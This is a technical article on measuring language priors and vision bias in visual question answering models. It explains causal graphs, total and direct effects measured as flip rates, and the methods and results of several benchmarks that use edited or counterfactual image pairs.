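# Measuring language priors in visual question answering with total and direct causal effects

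## Language priors, and why accuracy does not reveal them

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it, such as "What colour is the banana?", and returns a short answer in words. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the open-ended form of the task, in which people may ask anything about an image, and released a dataset of about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images. They had practical uses in mind, such as helping people with impaired sight. Scoring is also easy to automate, because many answers are only a few words long and a program can compare them with people's answers.

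Now suppose the photograph shows a green banana and the model answers "yellow". It may have misjudged the colour, or it may not have used the banana's colour at all. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model trained on thousands of questions can learn to answer "yellow" whenever a question contains both "colour" and "banana". That answer is correct for most photographs of bananas, so the habit is exposed only when the banana is another colour.

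A language prior is a model's tendency to give the answer that the question alone makes likely, whatever the image shows. "Language bias" is a common name for this tendency or for the errors it leads to. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a fill-in-the-blank task. The picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The caption leaves out the word for what some women are playing on the beach, and the model fills in "volleyball".

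Some expectation of this kind is useful, because a model without any might answer "two" to a question about colour. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a good part, which narrows the candidates to colour words when the question begins with "what color", from a bad part, which ties bananas to yellow.

Vision bias is a model's tendency to answer from something salient in the image while ignoring what the question asks. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Unimodal Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) show a model a picture of The Shard, a London skyscraper, and ask about a representative building in Berlin. The model answers "The Shard". Vision bias and language priors both involve a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. For example, the word "banana" predicts the answer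 "yellow" very well, but the answer is right because of the color of the peel.

### How researchers found the problem

The first VQA dataset was full of such cues, and Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) counted some of them in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". On questions that begin "Do you see a", always answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question scores 87%, because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and rarely asked about objects that weren't there, such as a clock tower in a picture without one.

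Goyal and colleagues designed VQA v2 to make the image necessary for answering the question. For each question and image, they showed crowd workers 24 similar images and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The dataset has about 1.1 million combinations of image and question, most of them in such pairs. A program that reads only the question must give the same answer for both images in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong. Balancing answers only across the whole dataset would not have ensured this, because "yes" and "no" could be equally common overall while the answer to "Is there a clock" was still "yes" 98% of the time.

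The workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, partly because some concepts are rare. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a banana that is not yellow, so the repair missed the textbook case of a language prior. Later tests avoid this shortage by making their own pictures. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) uses line drawings of familiar objects, filled with either the usual colour or a wrong one.

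Models trained on the old data did worse on the new data. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. Language priors may not explain the whole drop, since the paired images look alike and are harder to tell apart. Results by pair are more revealing. HieCoAtt, another model of the time, had an accuracy of 50.3% on the balanced data, but it answered correctly for both images in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. If its correct answers had been spread randomly across the images, it would have been right on both in about a quarter of the pairs.

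The training and test questions in VQA v2 still have similar distributions of answers, so any preference that a model learns in training still helps it at test time. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) made the two distributions different. It grouped questions by their opening words and their correct answer (say, "What color is the" with "white") and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Colour questions might then be mostly about white and black things in training and mostly about red things in the test. The images come from the same collection as before. About 96% of the test answers are also among the thousand most common training answers, so unfamiliar words cannot explain much of models' failure on the new test.

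On this rearranged dataset, VQA-CP v2, MCB scored 36.33%, compared with 59.71% on the ordinary split. A model that received only the question fell from 43.01% to 15.95%. The ranking of models also changed. A model called SAN scored slightly higher than another, NMN, on the ordinary split (52.02% versus 51.62%) but lower on VQA-CP v2 (24.96% versus 27.47%).

These drops are good evidence that the models of the time relied on answer frequencies. But the shift has drawbacks as a way to measure that reliance. It is harsh by design, because the most common training answer to a type of question is nearly always wrong in the test. It also requires retraining the model on the rearranged data, which is usually impossible for a finished model from another laboratory.

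### What a single accuracy figure leaves open

If 70 of the 100 banana photographs in a test show yellow bananas, a model that ignores the images and always answers "yellow" scores 70%. A model that uses the image every time but gets 30 colours wrong also scores 70%.

| Model | Right on the 70 yellow bananas | Right on the 30 others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yellow" | 70 | 0 | 70% |
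| Uses every image, errs on 3 in 10 | 49 | 21 | 70% |
| Uses half the images perfectly, otherwise answers "yellow" | 70 | 15 | 85% |

Overall accuracy here is 0.7 times the accuracy on yellow bananas plus 0.3 times the accuracy on the others, so many different models can have the same overall accuracy. If a model reads the colour perfectly on a share *s* of the photographs and answers "yellow" on the rest, its accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3*s*. The model in the third row ignores half the images and still reaches 85%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would prefer it to the model in the second row, which never ignores an image.

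Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) in effect did this with current models in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of images, one ordinary and one with an unusual number of parts (a rabbit with four ears, for instance), and asked 16 models to count the parts. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the edits were not hard to see. In about three quarters of their errors on edited images, the models gave exactly the usual number. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, well behind the open-weight Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. Counting the ears on an ordinary rabbit gives the same answer as recalling how many ears rabbits have, so we cannot tell from accuracy on ordinary images which of the two a model is doing.

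Older models did worse still on a similar test. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five leading models of that year on altered pictures, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models scored 100% on the unmodified pictures but averaged 17.05% when counting in the altered ones, where 75.7% of their answers were the ones common knowledge would suggest. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, report 60.3% for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same benchmark. They also built a new set of cases on which six recent models score between 17.8% and 31.3%. But they kept only cases that Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed, so those scores show that hard cases are still easy to find but are weak evidence of how common they are.

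Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model can fail even when it has the evidence it needs. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed questions that could be solved from the text alone and questions that models already found easy. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, failed on about a third of the remaining questions even with three tries, but Su and colleagues caution that such failures do not establish their own causes. Fang and colleagues found cases where the small model Gemma 3 4B repeated a wrong guess that it had also made from the text alone. In those same cases, it correctly answered 92.9% of questions such as "Is soccer being played in the image?"

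That figure may overstate the model's performance, because the right answer to those questions was always "yes". Models lean towards "yes", which is why Alzahrani and colleagues avoid yes/no questions. Still, the figure suggests that "never looks" is imprecise, since the model may well process the image without it changing the answer.

### Changing one thing at a time

Reporting accuracy separately for yellow bananas and for the others would expose the model that always answers "yellow". But if most of the green bananas in the test hang on trees, a model that answers "green" whenever there are leaves in the picture would do well on both groups without using the colour of the fruit. Sorting existing photographs is observation, so factors that tend to occur together in the world also tend to occur together in the sample. An intervention sets one factor to a chosen value and leaves the others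 unchanged, which statisticians write as do(*X* = *x*). Here it would mean changing the banana's colour and keeping the leaves.

A causal graph is a drawing of what affects what. Each factor is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that a change in the first can bring about a change in the second. For the banana, with the question fixed, a small one will do:

```
image → correct answer → model's answer
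image → model's answer
```

In the upper line, the image determines the correct answer, which should determine the model's output. The arrow from the correct answer to the output represents the model working out what is correct, since it has no access to the answer key. The lower line covers every other way the image affects the output, such as through the leaves. A factor in the middle of a route, like the correct answer here, is called a mediator.

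The total effect of the image is how much the model's answer changes when an experimenter changes the image and lets the correct answer change with it. The direct effect is how much the model's answer changes when the image changes but the correct answer, which is the mediator, stays the same. If the question is what color the banana is, replacing a yellow banana with a green one should change the model's answer, but moving the yellow banana from a kitchen table to a market stall should not. A model that relies entirely on its language prior answers "yellow" every time, so the image has neither a total nor a direct effect on its answer.

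Total and direct effects are also used outside VQA. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates them with a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also makes thrombosis more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancy. The total effect combines the pill's direct harm with this protection, so it could be near zero even if the direct effect is harmful. In a discrimination case, the court needs to know the direct effect of race, that is, whether the employer would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

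Niu and colleagues applied these ideas to VQA by studying the effect of the question. They define the language prior as the question's direct effect on the answer, the part that would remain if the model got no information from the image. Chen and colleagues intervene on the image as well.

With people, some direct effects are very hard to get at. Pearl points out that measuring them would take two tests on the same patients, once with the treatment and once without, and a patient who has had the treatment can no longer serve as an untreated one. A VQA model can. An experimenter can put the same question to the same model with one thing changed in the image, and in a fresh session the first trial leaves no trace in the second. (If the model picks its words partly at random, repeating the unchanged trial shows how much of the difference is chance.)

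Alzahrani and colleagues used this freedom to look for what triggers the wrong counts. When they replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy hardly changed. When they blurred everything in the edited pictures except the parts that the question was about, accuracy rose by 4.3 points on average. So the model seems to give the usual number at least partly because it recognises the parrot in the picture, and reading the parrot's name adds little. Neither definition above fits this well, because the expected number does not come from the question alone, as a language prior requires, and the model does not ignore the question, as vision bias requires.

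## The causal graph and the two effects

The small graph for the banana treats the image as a single thing, so it can't distinguish a change in the fruit from a change in its surroundings. That requires splitting the image into parts. Chen and colleagues split both the image and the question, adapting a scheme that Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) devised for arithmetic word problems in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*.

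Suppose a model receives a daytime photograph of The Shard and the question "Which country is this building in?" The question, Q, has a meaning, S, which is what the asker wants to know, and a wording, T. "In what country does this building stand?" has the same S but a different T. The image, I, contains a core entity, E, which is what the question is about (The Shard), and a visual context, C, which is everything else, such as the sky, the river and the neighbouring roofs. The ground truth, G, is the correct answer, "United Kingdom", and A is the model's answer.

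```
wanted:     I → E → G → A
            Q → S → G → A

unwanted:   I → C → A
            I → E → A
            Q → T → A
            Q → S → A
```

G depends on both E and S, because an image of The Shard has no correct answer without a question about it. On the wanted paths, the model uses the building in the image and the meaning of the question to work out the country. C and T have no arrow to G, because a cloudy sky or a different phrasing doesn't change which country the building is in.

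The unwanted paths all skip G. Two of them start from the image. On the path from C to A, a model might answer "United Kingdom" because the sky is grey. On the direct path from E to A, a famous tower prompts an answer that doesn't fit the question, as when the model answered "The Shard" to a question about Berlin. Language priors are the unwanted paths that start from the question. The model may go straight from S to the country that is most often right for such questions, or from T to an answer that often followed the same wording in training.

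The core entity in a picture depends on the question. If someone asks whether the photograph was taken at night, the sky is the core entity and The Shard is context.

The graph also treats the path from context to answer as unwanted, even when the context is useful evidence. Someone who doesn't recognise the tower but notices a red double-decker bus beside it can reasonably guess that the building is in the United Kingdom. The path is still unwanted because the bus doesn't determine where the building is, and a red bus beside the Eiffel Tower would not change the correct answer from France. A model that relies on good contextual evidence when it is unsure will therefore look less robust, even if this makes it right more often on ordinary photographs.

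### The formulas

Let P be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers for the original image and question, and P′ its probabilities after an intervention. The distance δ(P, P′) is 1 if the most probable answer has changed and 0 if it has not. Each effect of the image is an average of this distance over many new images I′:

```
TCE(I on A) = average of δ(P, P′) over I′ from P(I)
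DCE(C → A)  = average of δ(P, P′) over I′ from P(I | E)
DCE(E → A)  = average of δ(P, P′) over I′ from P(I | C, G)

with P = P(A | Q, I) and P′ = P(A | Q, do(I = I′))
```

TCE stands for total causal effect and DCE for direct causal effect, here the effect along the single arrow in the brackets. The three formulas differ only in where the new images come from. P(I) covers all images, P(I | E) only those with the same core entity, and P(I | C, G) only those with the same context and the same correct answer. Since δ is always 0 or 1, each average is a flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model gives two different answers. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same 0-or-1 distance. It adds irrelevant material to the input, such as an unrelated screenshot in a mainly text-based task, and treats the change in the prediction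 as a causal effect.

For The Shard, the three kinds of new image look like this:

| New image | Core entity | Context | Correct answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower in Paris | changes | changes | changes to France | TCE(I on A) |
| The Shard at night | stays | changes | stays | DCE(C → A) |
| Another London tower in a similar setting | changes | stays | stays | DCE(E → A) |

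A model that identifies buildings and their locations changes its answer for the Eiffel Tower and keeps it for the other two. A model that associates floodlit glass towers with Dubai may switch to "United Arab Emirates" when The Shard is shown at night, and that switch adds to DCE(C → A).

The formula for DCE(C → A) doesn't mention G because fixing the question and the entity also fixes the correct answer. The formula for DCE(E → A) has to hold G fixed because the entity affects the answer along two paths, one of which is wanted, and only swaps between entities with the same correct answer keep the wanted path inactive. It also has to hold C fixed, or a change of scenery could cause flips that the formula would count as effects of the entity.

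Flips on the third kind of pair are harder to interpret than the formula implies. Suppose the model recognizes The Shard but mistakes the other London tower for an office block in Chicago and answers "United States". It may have followed a shortcut from glass towers to the United States, or it may have used the visual details of the image but not recognized the building.

Chen and colleagues did not measure DCE(E → A) on MORE, the dataset they built for their tests, because its questions take several steps of reasoning from the entity to the answer, and changing the entity in such questions tends to change the answer. For example, it is easy to find another building in the United Kingdom, but almost no other building has an architect born in the same year.

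The effects of the question have the same form. Here the image stays put and the question changes:

```
TCE(Q on A) = average of δ(P, P′) over Q′ from P(Q)
DCE(T → A)  = average of δ(P, P′) over Q′ from P(Q | S)

with P′ = P(A | do(Q = Q′), I)
```

If the picture still shows The Shard, changing the question to "How tall is this building?" should change the answer, but changing it to "In what country does this building stand?" should not. A model with a strong vision bias might answer "The Shard" whatever the question, which would make TCE(Q on A) zero.

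### A change of definition between versions

In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Chen and colleagues held G fixed and described the result as the strength of a direct path from I to A. In the final version, published that November in the *Findings* of the EMNLP conference, they held E fixed and described a path from C to A.

The older condition allows many more images. For an image of The Shard, it allows The Shard at night, the other London tower, and Edinburgh Castle, where both the building and the surroundings differ but the country is the same. If the model's answer changes between the two images in one of these pairs, the cause could be the context, the entity or both.

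This makes the older number depend on the mix of images. If a model changes its answer on 10% of context changes and 40% of swaps between buildings in the same country, its direct effect under the older definition is 25% when the test has equal numbers of each, and 13% when nine in ten pairs change only the context. Under the newer definition, it is 10% in both cases. The newer definition is clearer, but Edinburgh Castle now falls outside both direct effects because it keeps neither the entity nor the context of the original. If a model handles each kind of change well separately but does badly when they are combined, neither DCE will detect this.

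### What it means to hold the correct answer fixed

The words "direct effect" come from a setting in which the mediator is something that an experimenter could set. Pearl, whose paper first appeared in 2001, considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Let *x* stand for treatment, *x\** for no treatment, Z for the amount of aspirin and Y for recovery. Pearl distinguishes two direct effects of the drug:

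```
controlled direct effect = Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)
natural direct effect    = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)
```

For the controlled effect, the experimenter gives the patient the same dose of aspirin, *z*, with and without the drug. For the natural effect, the patient takes the drug with the dose of aspirin he would have taken without it, Z(*x\**). The two effects can differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because this patient takes no aspirin without treatment, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter chooses a dose above zero.

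The ground truth is not like aspirin. It is a fact about the world, in this case about where The Shard stands, and the model has no part that holds it. No experimenter can show the model The Shard while setting the correct answer to "France". Holding G fixed can therefore only mean selecting pairs of images that happen to have the same correct answer. (Stolfo and colleagues do the equivalent when they pick new numbers that leave the result of a sum unchanged.)

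Pearl's distinction makes no difference for pairs like these. Let *x\** be a picture of The Shard by day and *x* a picture of it at night. G is "United Kingdom" for both, so setting G to that value is the same as leaving it at its daytime value. Both formulas, and the total effect of this swap, therefore reduce to a comparison of the model's answers to the two pictures. If the new image is instead the Eiffel Tower, both formulas require the model's answer to a picture of the Eiffel Tower for which the correct country is the United Kingdom. No such picture exists, so the direct effect is undefined for answer-changing pairs.

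A DCE is a total effect on a chosen set of pairs. It is still worth measuring, because a flip on an answer-preserving pair means the model got at least one of the two images wrong, whatever happened inside it. But it doesn't block a causal path through the model the way fixing a patient's aspirin intake blocks one through the body. To do that, an experimenter would need access to the model's internals, to find its representation of the country and hold it constant while the picture changed.

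Averaging partly recovers the natural direct effect. Von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2021) explain how the controlled and natural direct effects differ in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, using data from early in the pandemic. The cause is the country that reports a case, the outcome is death, and the mediator is the patient's age. Each age group has its own controlled direct effect, such as the difference in fatality risk between China and Italy for people in their fifties. The natural direct effect is the average of these effects, weighted by each age group's share of the Chinese cases.

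A DCE in VQA combines its pairs in much the same way. Each pair keeps the correct answer of its original image, so answers that are common in the test set count for more. Suppose a model flips on 5% of context changes around British buildings and 25% around Czech buildings. For this same model, DCE(C → A) is 9% if 80% of the original images are British, and 15% if there are equal numbers of each. Reporting the flip rate separately for each correct answer would keep the results from depending on the mix of answers, as long as there were enough pairs for each.

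VQA avoids one objection that *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* raises against natural direct effects in medicine, which is that they would require fixing the mediator at a different level for each person, including levels nobody has observed. In VQA, the experimenter knows the correct answer for the original image and can look for a second image with the same answer.

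### Total effect over all images

The formula for TCE(I on A) averages over all images, and many of these leave the correct answer as it was. Someone who starts from The Shard and picks another photograph of a building at random may well pick Tower Bridge. (If the photograph shows no building, the question has no answer, so such images have to go in any case.)

Suppose that 60% of the swaps change the correct answer. A model flips on 0.8 of those, which is good though not perfect, and also on 0.3 of the swaps that leave the correct answer alone, which is bad. Its total effect is:

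```
TCE = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60
```

The model should not have made a fifth of the flips in this total. A perfect model, which flips on every answer-changing swap and on none of the others, has a TCE of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, which is also 0.60. So the formula, applied literally, gives both models the same value, and a higher value is not always better. The value also depends on the choice of images. If 90% of the swaps changed the correct answer, the imperfect model would reach 0.75 without having improved.

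In practice, Chen and colleagues estimated the total effect using only pairs that change the correct answer. On such pairs the imperfect model scores 0.8 and the perfect one 1, so it makes sense to read the number as sensitivity. This estimate is the flip rate on answer-changing pairs, just as DCE is the flip rate on a kind of answer-preserving pair. It differs from the total effect defined by the formula, and anyone who repeats the measurement with randomly chosen images will get a different quantity under the same name.

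### Why the difference is not an indirect effect

An indirect effect is one that runs through a mediator, which here is the correct answer. When effects are measured as flip rates, subtracting the direct effect from the total effect does not give an indirect effect. For example, if the total effect is 0.8 and the direct effect is 0.3, the difference of 0.5 cannot be read as the effect that runs through the correct answer.

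One problem is that flip rates have no sign, whereas Pearl's effects are differences that can be positive or negative. For example, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that in early March 2020, the share of confirmed Covid-19 cases that ended in death was lower in Italy than in China in every age group, but higher in Italy overall because far more of the Italian patients were elderly. Going from China to Italy thus had a negative direct effect on the fatality rate but a positive total effect. A flip rate only measures how often the answer changes, so it can't show that two influences worked in opposite directions.

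Signed direct and indirect effects don't always sum to the total effect. Pearl proves that the total effect of changing *x\** to *x* equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from *x* to *x\**. This always reduces to the sum of a direct and an indirect effect only in a linear model. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* similarly warns that if the cause and the mediator interact, the total effect minus the controlled direct effect has no meaningful causal interpretation. In counterfactual VQA, "direct effect" has a different meaning, and the direct and indirect effects do sum to the total effect. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025), for instance, divides the total effect into a natural direct effect and a "total indirect effect".

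A flip is a highly nonlinear measure because the answer can change at most once in each comparison. Suppose we go from The Shard by day to the Eiffel Tower at night, and that changing either the light or the tower alone would change the model's answer. Each change then has an effect of 1, and both together also have an effect of 1. Subtracting the effect of the light from the combined effect leaves 0 for the tower, even though changing only the tower would have changed the answer.

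The same thing happens with rates over many pairs. Suppose a model's answer flips on 0.8 of the pairs when the tower and its surroundings both change, and on 0.3 when only the surroundings of the same towers change. For simplicity, assume that the answer flips on the combined change exactly when at least one of the two changes would flip it alone. Then changing only the tower could flip the answer on anywhere from 0.5 of the pairs, if no pair would flip for both reasons, to 0.8, if every pair that flips with the surroundings would also flip with the tower. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.8 gives 0.5 in all of these cases.

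## Building the image pairs

Measuring either effect assumes that the two images in a pair differ only in what the experimenter meant to change. In practice, something else usually changes too, and what that is depends on how the experimenter makes the second image.

There are five common methods:

| Method | What stays fixed | What can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Use another photograph | The question, and the core entity if the experimenter selects for it | Distance, angle, light, how much of the entity is visible |
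| Remove an object and fill the hole | Everything outside the hole | Smears in the filling, leftover shadows and reflections |
| Paint a different object into the hole | Everything outside the hole | The new object may be hard to recognise, and its neighbours may suffer damage |
| Swap the model's internal features for one object | The features of all the other objects | The new features may not fit the rest of the scene |
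| Render both images from a description | Everything except the edited item in the description | The images may not look like photographs |

Using another photograph avoids editing, and Chen and colleagues chose this method for the MORE study. But two photographs of The Shard may show it from different sides, and a model may fail on the second because it doesn't recognise the tower from that side.

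Editing keeps more of the picture the same, but its errors bias the flip rates. A visible smear may change the model's answer, which makes the model look less robust on an answer-preserving pair and more sensitive on an answer-changing one. If an edit should turn a yellow banana green but leaves it yellow, even a model that uses the image correctly will keep its answer, and the experimenter will wrongly record a lack of sensitivity.

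Rendering avoids both errors. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 515 of its 687 answer-changing pairs. A program starts with a description of the scene, changes one item, calculates the correct answer before and after the change, and draws both versions. But many of the scenes are puzzles, such as finding the order in which a pencil line passes a set of shapes, and the question alone hardly makes one order more likely than another. A model that gives the same answer for both versions of such a puzzle may have misread the picture, so the result is weak evidence of a language prior. The coloured line drawings in *When to Call an Apple Red* are better for measuring language priors, because a model can have expectations about the colour of an apple.

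### Removing objects

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, made both kinds of pair on a large scale by removing objects from photographs. Agarwal is not the Agrawal who proposed VQA. The three models they tested are much older than today's, so the scores don't show how current models perform, but the method still illustrates most of the choices involved in building the pairs.

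The image pairs are based on VQA v2, whose photographs come from COCO. Annotators had outlined objects from 80 categories in COCO's photographs. A program erased an object along its outline, and a neural network filled the hole to match the surroundings.

For answer-preserving pairs, the object had to be irrelevant to the question. Agarwal and colleagues drew up a list that links words to categories, so that "man", "player" and "he" all count as "person". They treated a category as irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer mentioned it. The program then removed every object of that category, provided that:

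- the largest one covered less than 10% of the image, because larger holes often came out badly distorted;
- they overlapped less than 10% of the area of the objects that the question or answer did mention;
- all ten people who had answered the question for VQA v2 had given the same answer.

This produced 108,239 edited test items. The word list is the weak point, because an object can be useful evidence even if no one mentions it. In one photograph of a soccer field, removing the ball made all three models switch their answer to "tennis". The correct answer was still soccer, as the field and the players showed, but the question was harder without the ball.

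For answer-changing pairs, Agarwal and colleagues used counting questions and removed one of the counted objects, so the correct answer dropped by one. They kept only photographs in which the number of outlined objects matched the number people had given. The removed object also could not overlap the others. This left 3,743 test items.

A bad edit is most likely to do harm where a model changes its answer, so they checked those cases. They sampled 4,960 irrelevant removals, across 65 types of question, on which at least one model had gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Three people judged whether the original answer still held. All three said yes for 91.3% of the items, so at least one person doubted the image in nearly 9% of these flips. At least one person called the answer wrong for about 4% of the items and ambiguous for about 6%. The share of good pairs in the whole set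 is probably higher, since this sample came only from flips.

CNN+LSTM, the simplest of the three models, joins a summary of the image to a summary of the question. SAAA gives more weight to some parts of the image than to others, and SNMN breaks the question into steps.

| | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original photographs | 60.21% | 70.26% | 66.04% |
| Answer changed after an irrelevant removal | 17.89% | 7.85% | 6.52% |
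| – from right to wrong | 7.44% | 3.47% | 2.85% |
| – from wrong to right | 6.93% | 2.79% | 2.55% |
| – from one wrong answer to another | 3.53% | 1.58% | 1.12% |
| Count failed to drop by one after a counted object's removal | 81.41% | 78.44% | 78.92% |

SAAA was the most accurate model but not the most robust. Accuracy on the edited images would have hidden most of the instability. CNN+LSTM's accuracy fell by only half a point even though more than one in six of its answers changed, because the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

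Changes from wrong to right can reveal that a model was relying on a shortcut. In one photograph, the models got the colour of a balloon right only after the program had removed a pink umbrella, presumably because the umbrella's colour had been influencing their answer.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that chance cannot explain how common these changes are. The models choose among 3,000 possible answers, so if an edit replaced a wrong answer with a random one, the new answer would be right once in 3,000 times. CNN+LSTM was wrong on 39.8% of the questions, so chance would change about 0.013% of all its answers from wrong to right, far below the observed 6.93%.

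That benchmark is much too low. A yes/no question has only one realistic alternative, so anything that changes a wrong "yes" produces a correct "no". Smears in the filling could therefore cause some of these changes. Some evidence suggests they weren't the main cause. Smears should do more harm when the hole is bigger, but CNN+LSTM went from right to wrong on about 7% of the smallest removals (under 1% of the image) and only slightly more, 8.7%, of the largest (9% to 10% of the image).

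In the last row of the table, a failure is any second answer that isn't exactly one less than the model's first answer. Both repeating "four" and going from "four" to "two" count as failures, so the row is not a flip rate. A model that is right on both photographs must lower its count by one, so the row implies that no model was right on both in more than about 22% of pairs. All three models counted correctly in only 39% to 50% of the original photographs, so much of the failure is probably an inability to count.

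Agarwal and colleagues then trained the models further on a mix of real and edited images. Adding all the images with irrelevant objects removed reduced flips only slightly, from 17.2% to 16.1% for CNN+LSTM and from 7.5% to 7.1% for SAAA. Gains were larger for some types of question. For questions beginning "Is this a", flips for CNN+LSTM were 12.7% after further training on real photographs alone and 9.8% when edited images were added.

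For counting, training on images with counted objects removed made a much bigger difference. CNN+LSTM failed to lower its count by one in 50.7% of pairs, compared with 83.8% after training on real photographs alone, and SAAA failed in 45.9%, compared with 77.7%. Accuracy on the original photographs fell by 1.6 points for CNN+LSTM and 0.6 points for SAAA. Training on both kinds of removal reduced the failures less, to 59.6% and 52.7%, but accuracy hardly changed.

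These gains may overstate what the models learned, because the same network edited both the training and the test images. A model that guesses "four" from the type of scene and subtracts one whenever it detects a filled patch would pass the counting test without counting.

### Swapping features inside the model

*SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids filled holes in the image by changing the model's object features instead of the pixels. Many VQA models of the time relied on a separate detector, which found the objects in a photograph and turned each into a list of numbers called a feature vector. *SwapMix* replaces the vector of one object that is irrelevant to the question with the vector of an object from elsewhere in the dataset. In one example, the question asks for the colour of a woman's dress, and the model's answer changes from "orange" to "white" when a soccer ball's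 vector replaces that of the tennis ball in the picture.

They also had a better way to decide which objects were irrelevant to a question. Their questions come from GQA, a dataset that records the reasoning steps for each question and the objects each step uses. An object that no step uses belongs to the context. For each context object, they tried ten replacements of a similar kind (a car in place of a bus) and up to ten of the same kind with different attributes (a yellow bus in place of a red one).

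They counted a question as relying on context if any of these swaps changed the answer. Among the questions each model had first answered correctly, the share that relied on context was 45.1% for MCAN and 10.1% for LXMERT, both now outdated models. LXMERT had trained on many more images and texts, but its training had included photographs from the test.

The 45.1% can't be compared with the flip rates for removed objects, where each pair involves a single edit. A photograph with ten context objects allows 200 swaps, and one change of answer among them is enough. If each swap had an independent 0.3% chance of changing the answer, the share of questions with at least one change would be:

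```
1 − 0.997^200 ≈ 0.45
```

Real swaps are not independent. With half as many swaps per object, the figure for MCAN was still 38.1%, but this calculation would give 26%. Some answers must therefore be much easier to flip than others, and the true flip rate per swap is probably above 0.3%.

The swaps were not always plausible either. When fewer than ten kinds of object were similar to the original, Gupta and colleagues added random ones to reach ten. They considered the effect negligible, but without the random kinds MCAN's figure falls from 45.1% to 40.3%. The method also requires access to a model's internals, and most current models divide the image into patches, so they have no single vector for each object.

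Some of MCAN's reliance on context came from poor visual recognition. Gupta and colleagues trained another version on human labels for the objects and their attributes instead of the detector's vectors, and its figure was only 16.4%. So a flip on an answer-preserving pair may mean that the model couldn't recognize the relevant object well and so relied on the surroundings.

Training MCAN with random swaps lowered its figure from 45.1% to 26.9%, but its accuracy fell from 70.6% to 61.0%. One would expect accuracy to fall if context is often good evidence, as the red bus was for The Shard.

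### Painting in a different object

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces ordinary objects with unexpected ones to test how far models judge an object's presence by what usually appears with it. For instance, a model may overlook a pair of skis if a bear is standing on them.

Xu and colleagues began with 757 photographs from COCO. For each, a program picked an object to replace (say, a skier), a context object that often appears with it (the skis), and candidate replacements that rarely appear with the context object. Gemini chose the most suitable candidate and described the new scene, and an image generator painted the replacement into the photograph. After removing poor results by hand, they had 1,387 edited images. The original and edited images, combined with questions of the form "Is there a bear in this image?", gave 9,709 image-question combinations.

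They report three measures:

```
CAC = accuracy on context objects in the originals − in the edited images
AAC = accuracy on absent objects in the edited images − in the originals
CHR = share of new objects that the model fails to report
```

CAC (contextual object accuracy change) shows whether a model stops detecting the skis once the skier is gone. AAC (absent object accuracy change) covers objects that often appear with the removed object but are in neither image. It rises if a model wrongly reports ski poles beside the skier but not beside the bear. CHR (counterfactual object hallucination rate) concerns the bear. Lower values are better on all three.

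| Model | CAC (points) | AAC (points) | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4% |

CAC and AAC use answer-preserving pairs, but they are differences in accuracy, so answers that change from right to wrong cancel those that change from wrong to right. GPT-4o has a CAC of 3.6 points, so the model changed its answer about the context object on at least 3.6% of pairs, and possibly on many more.

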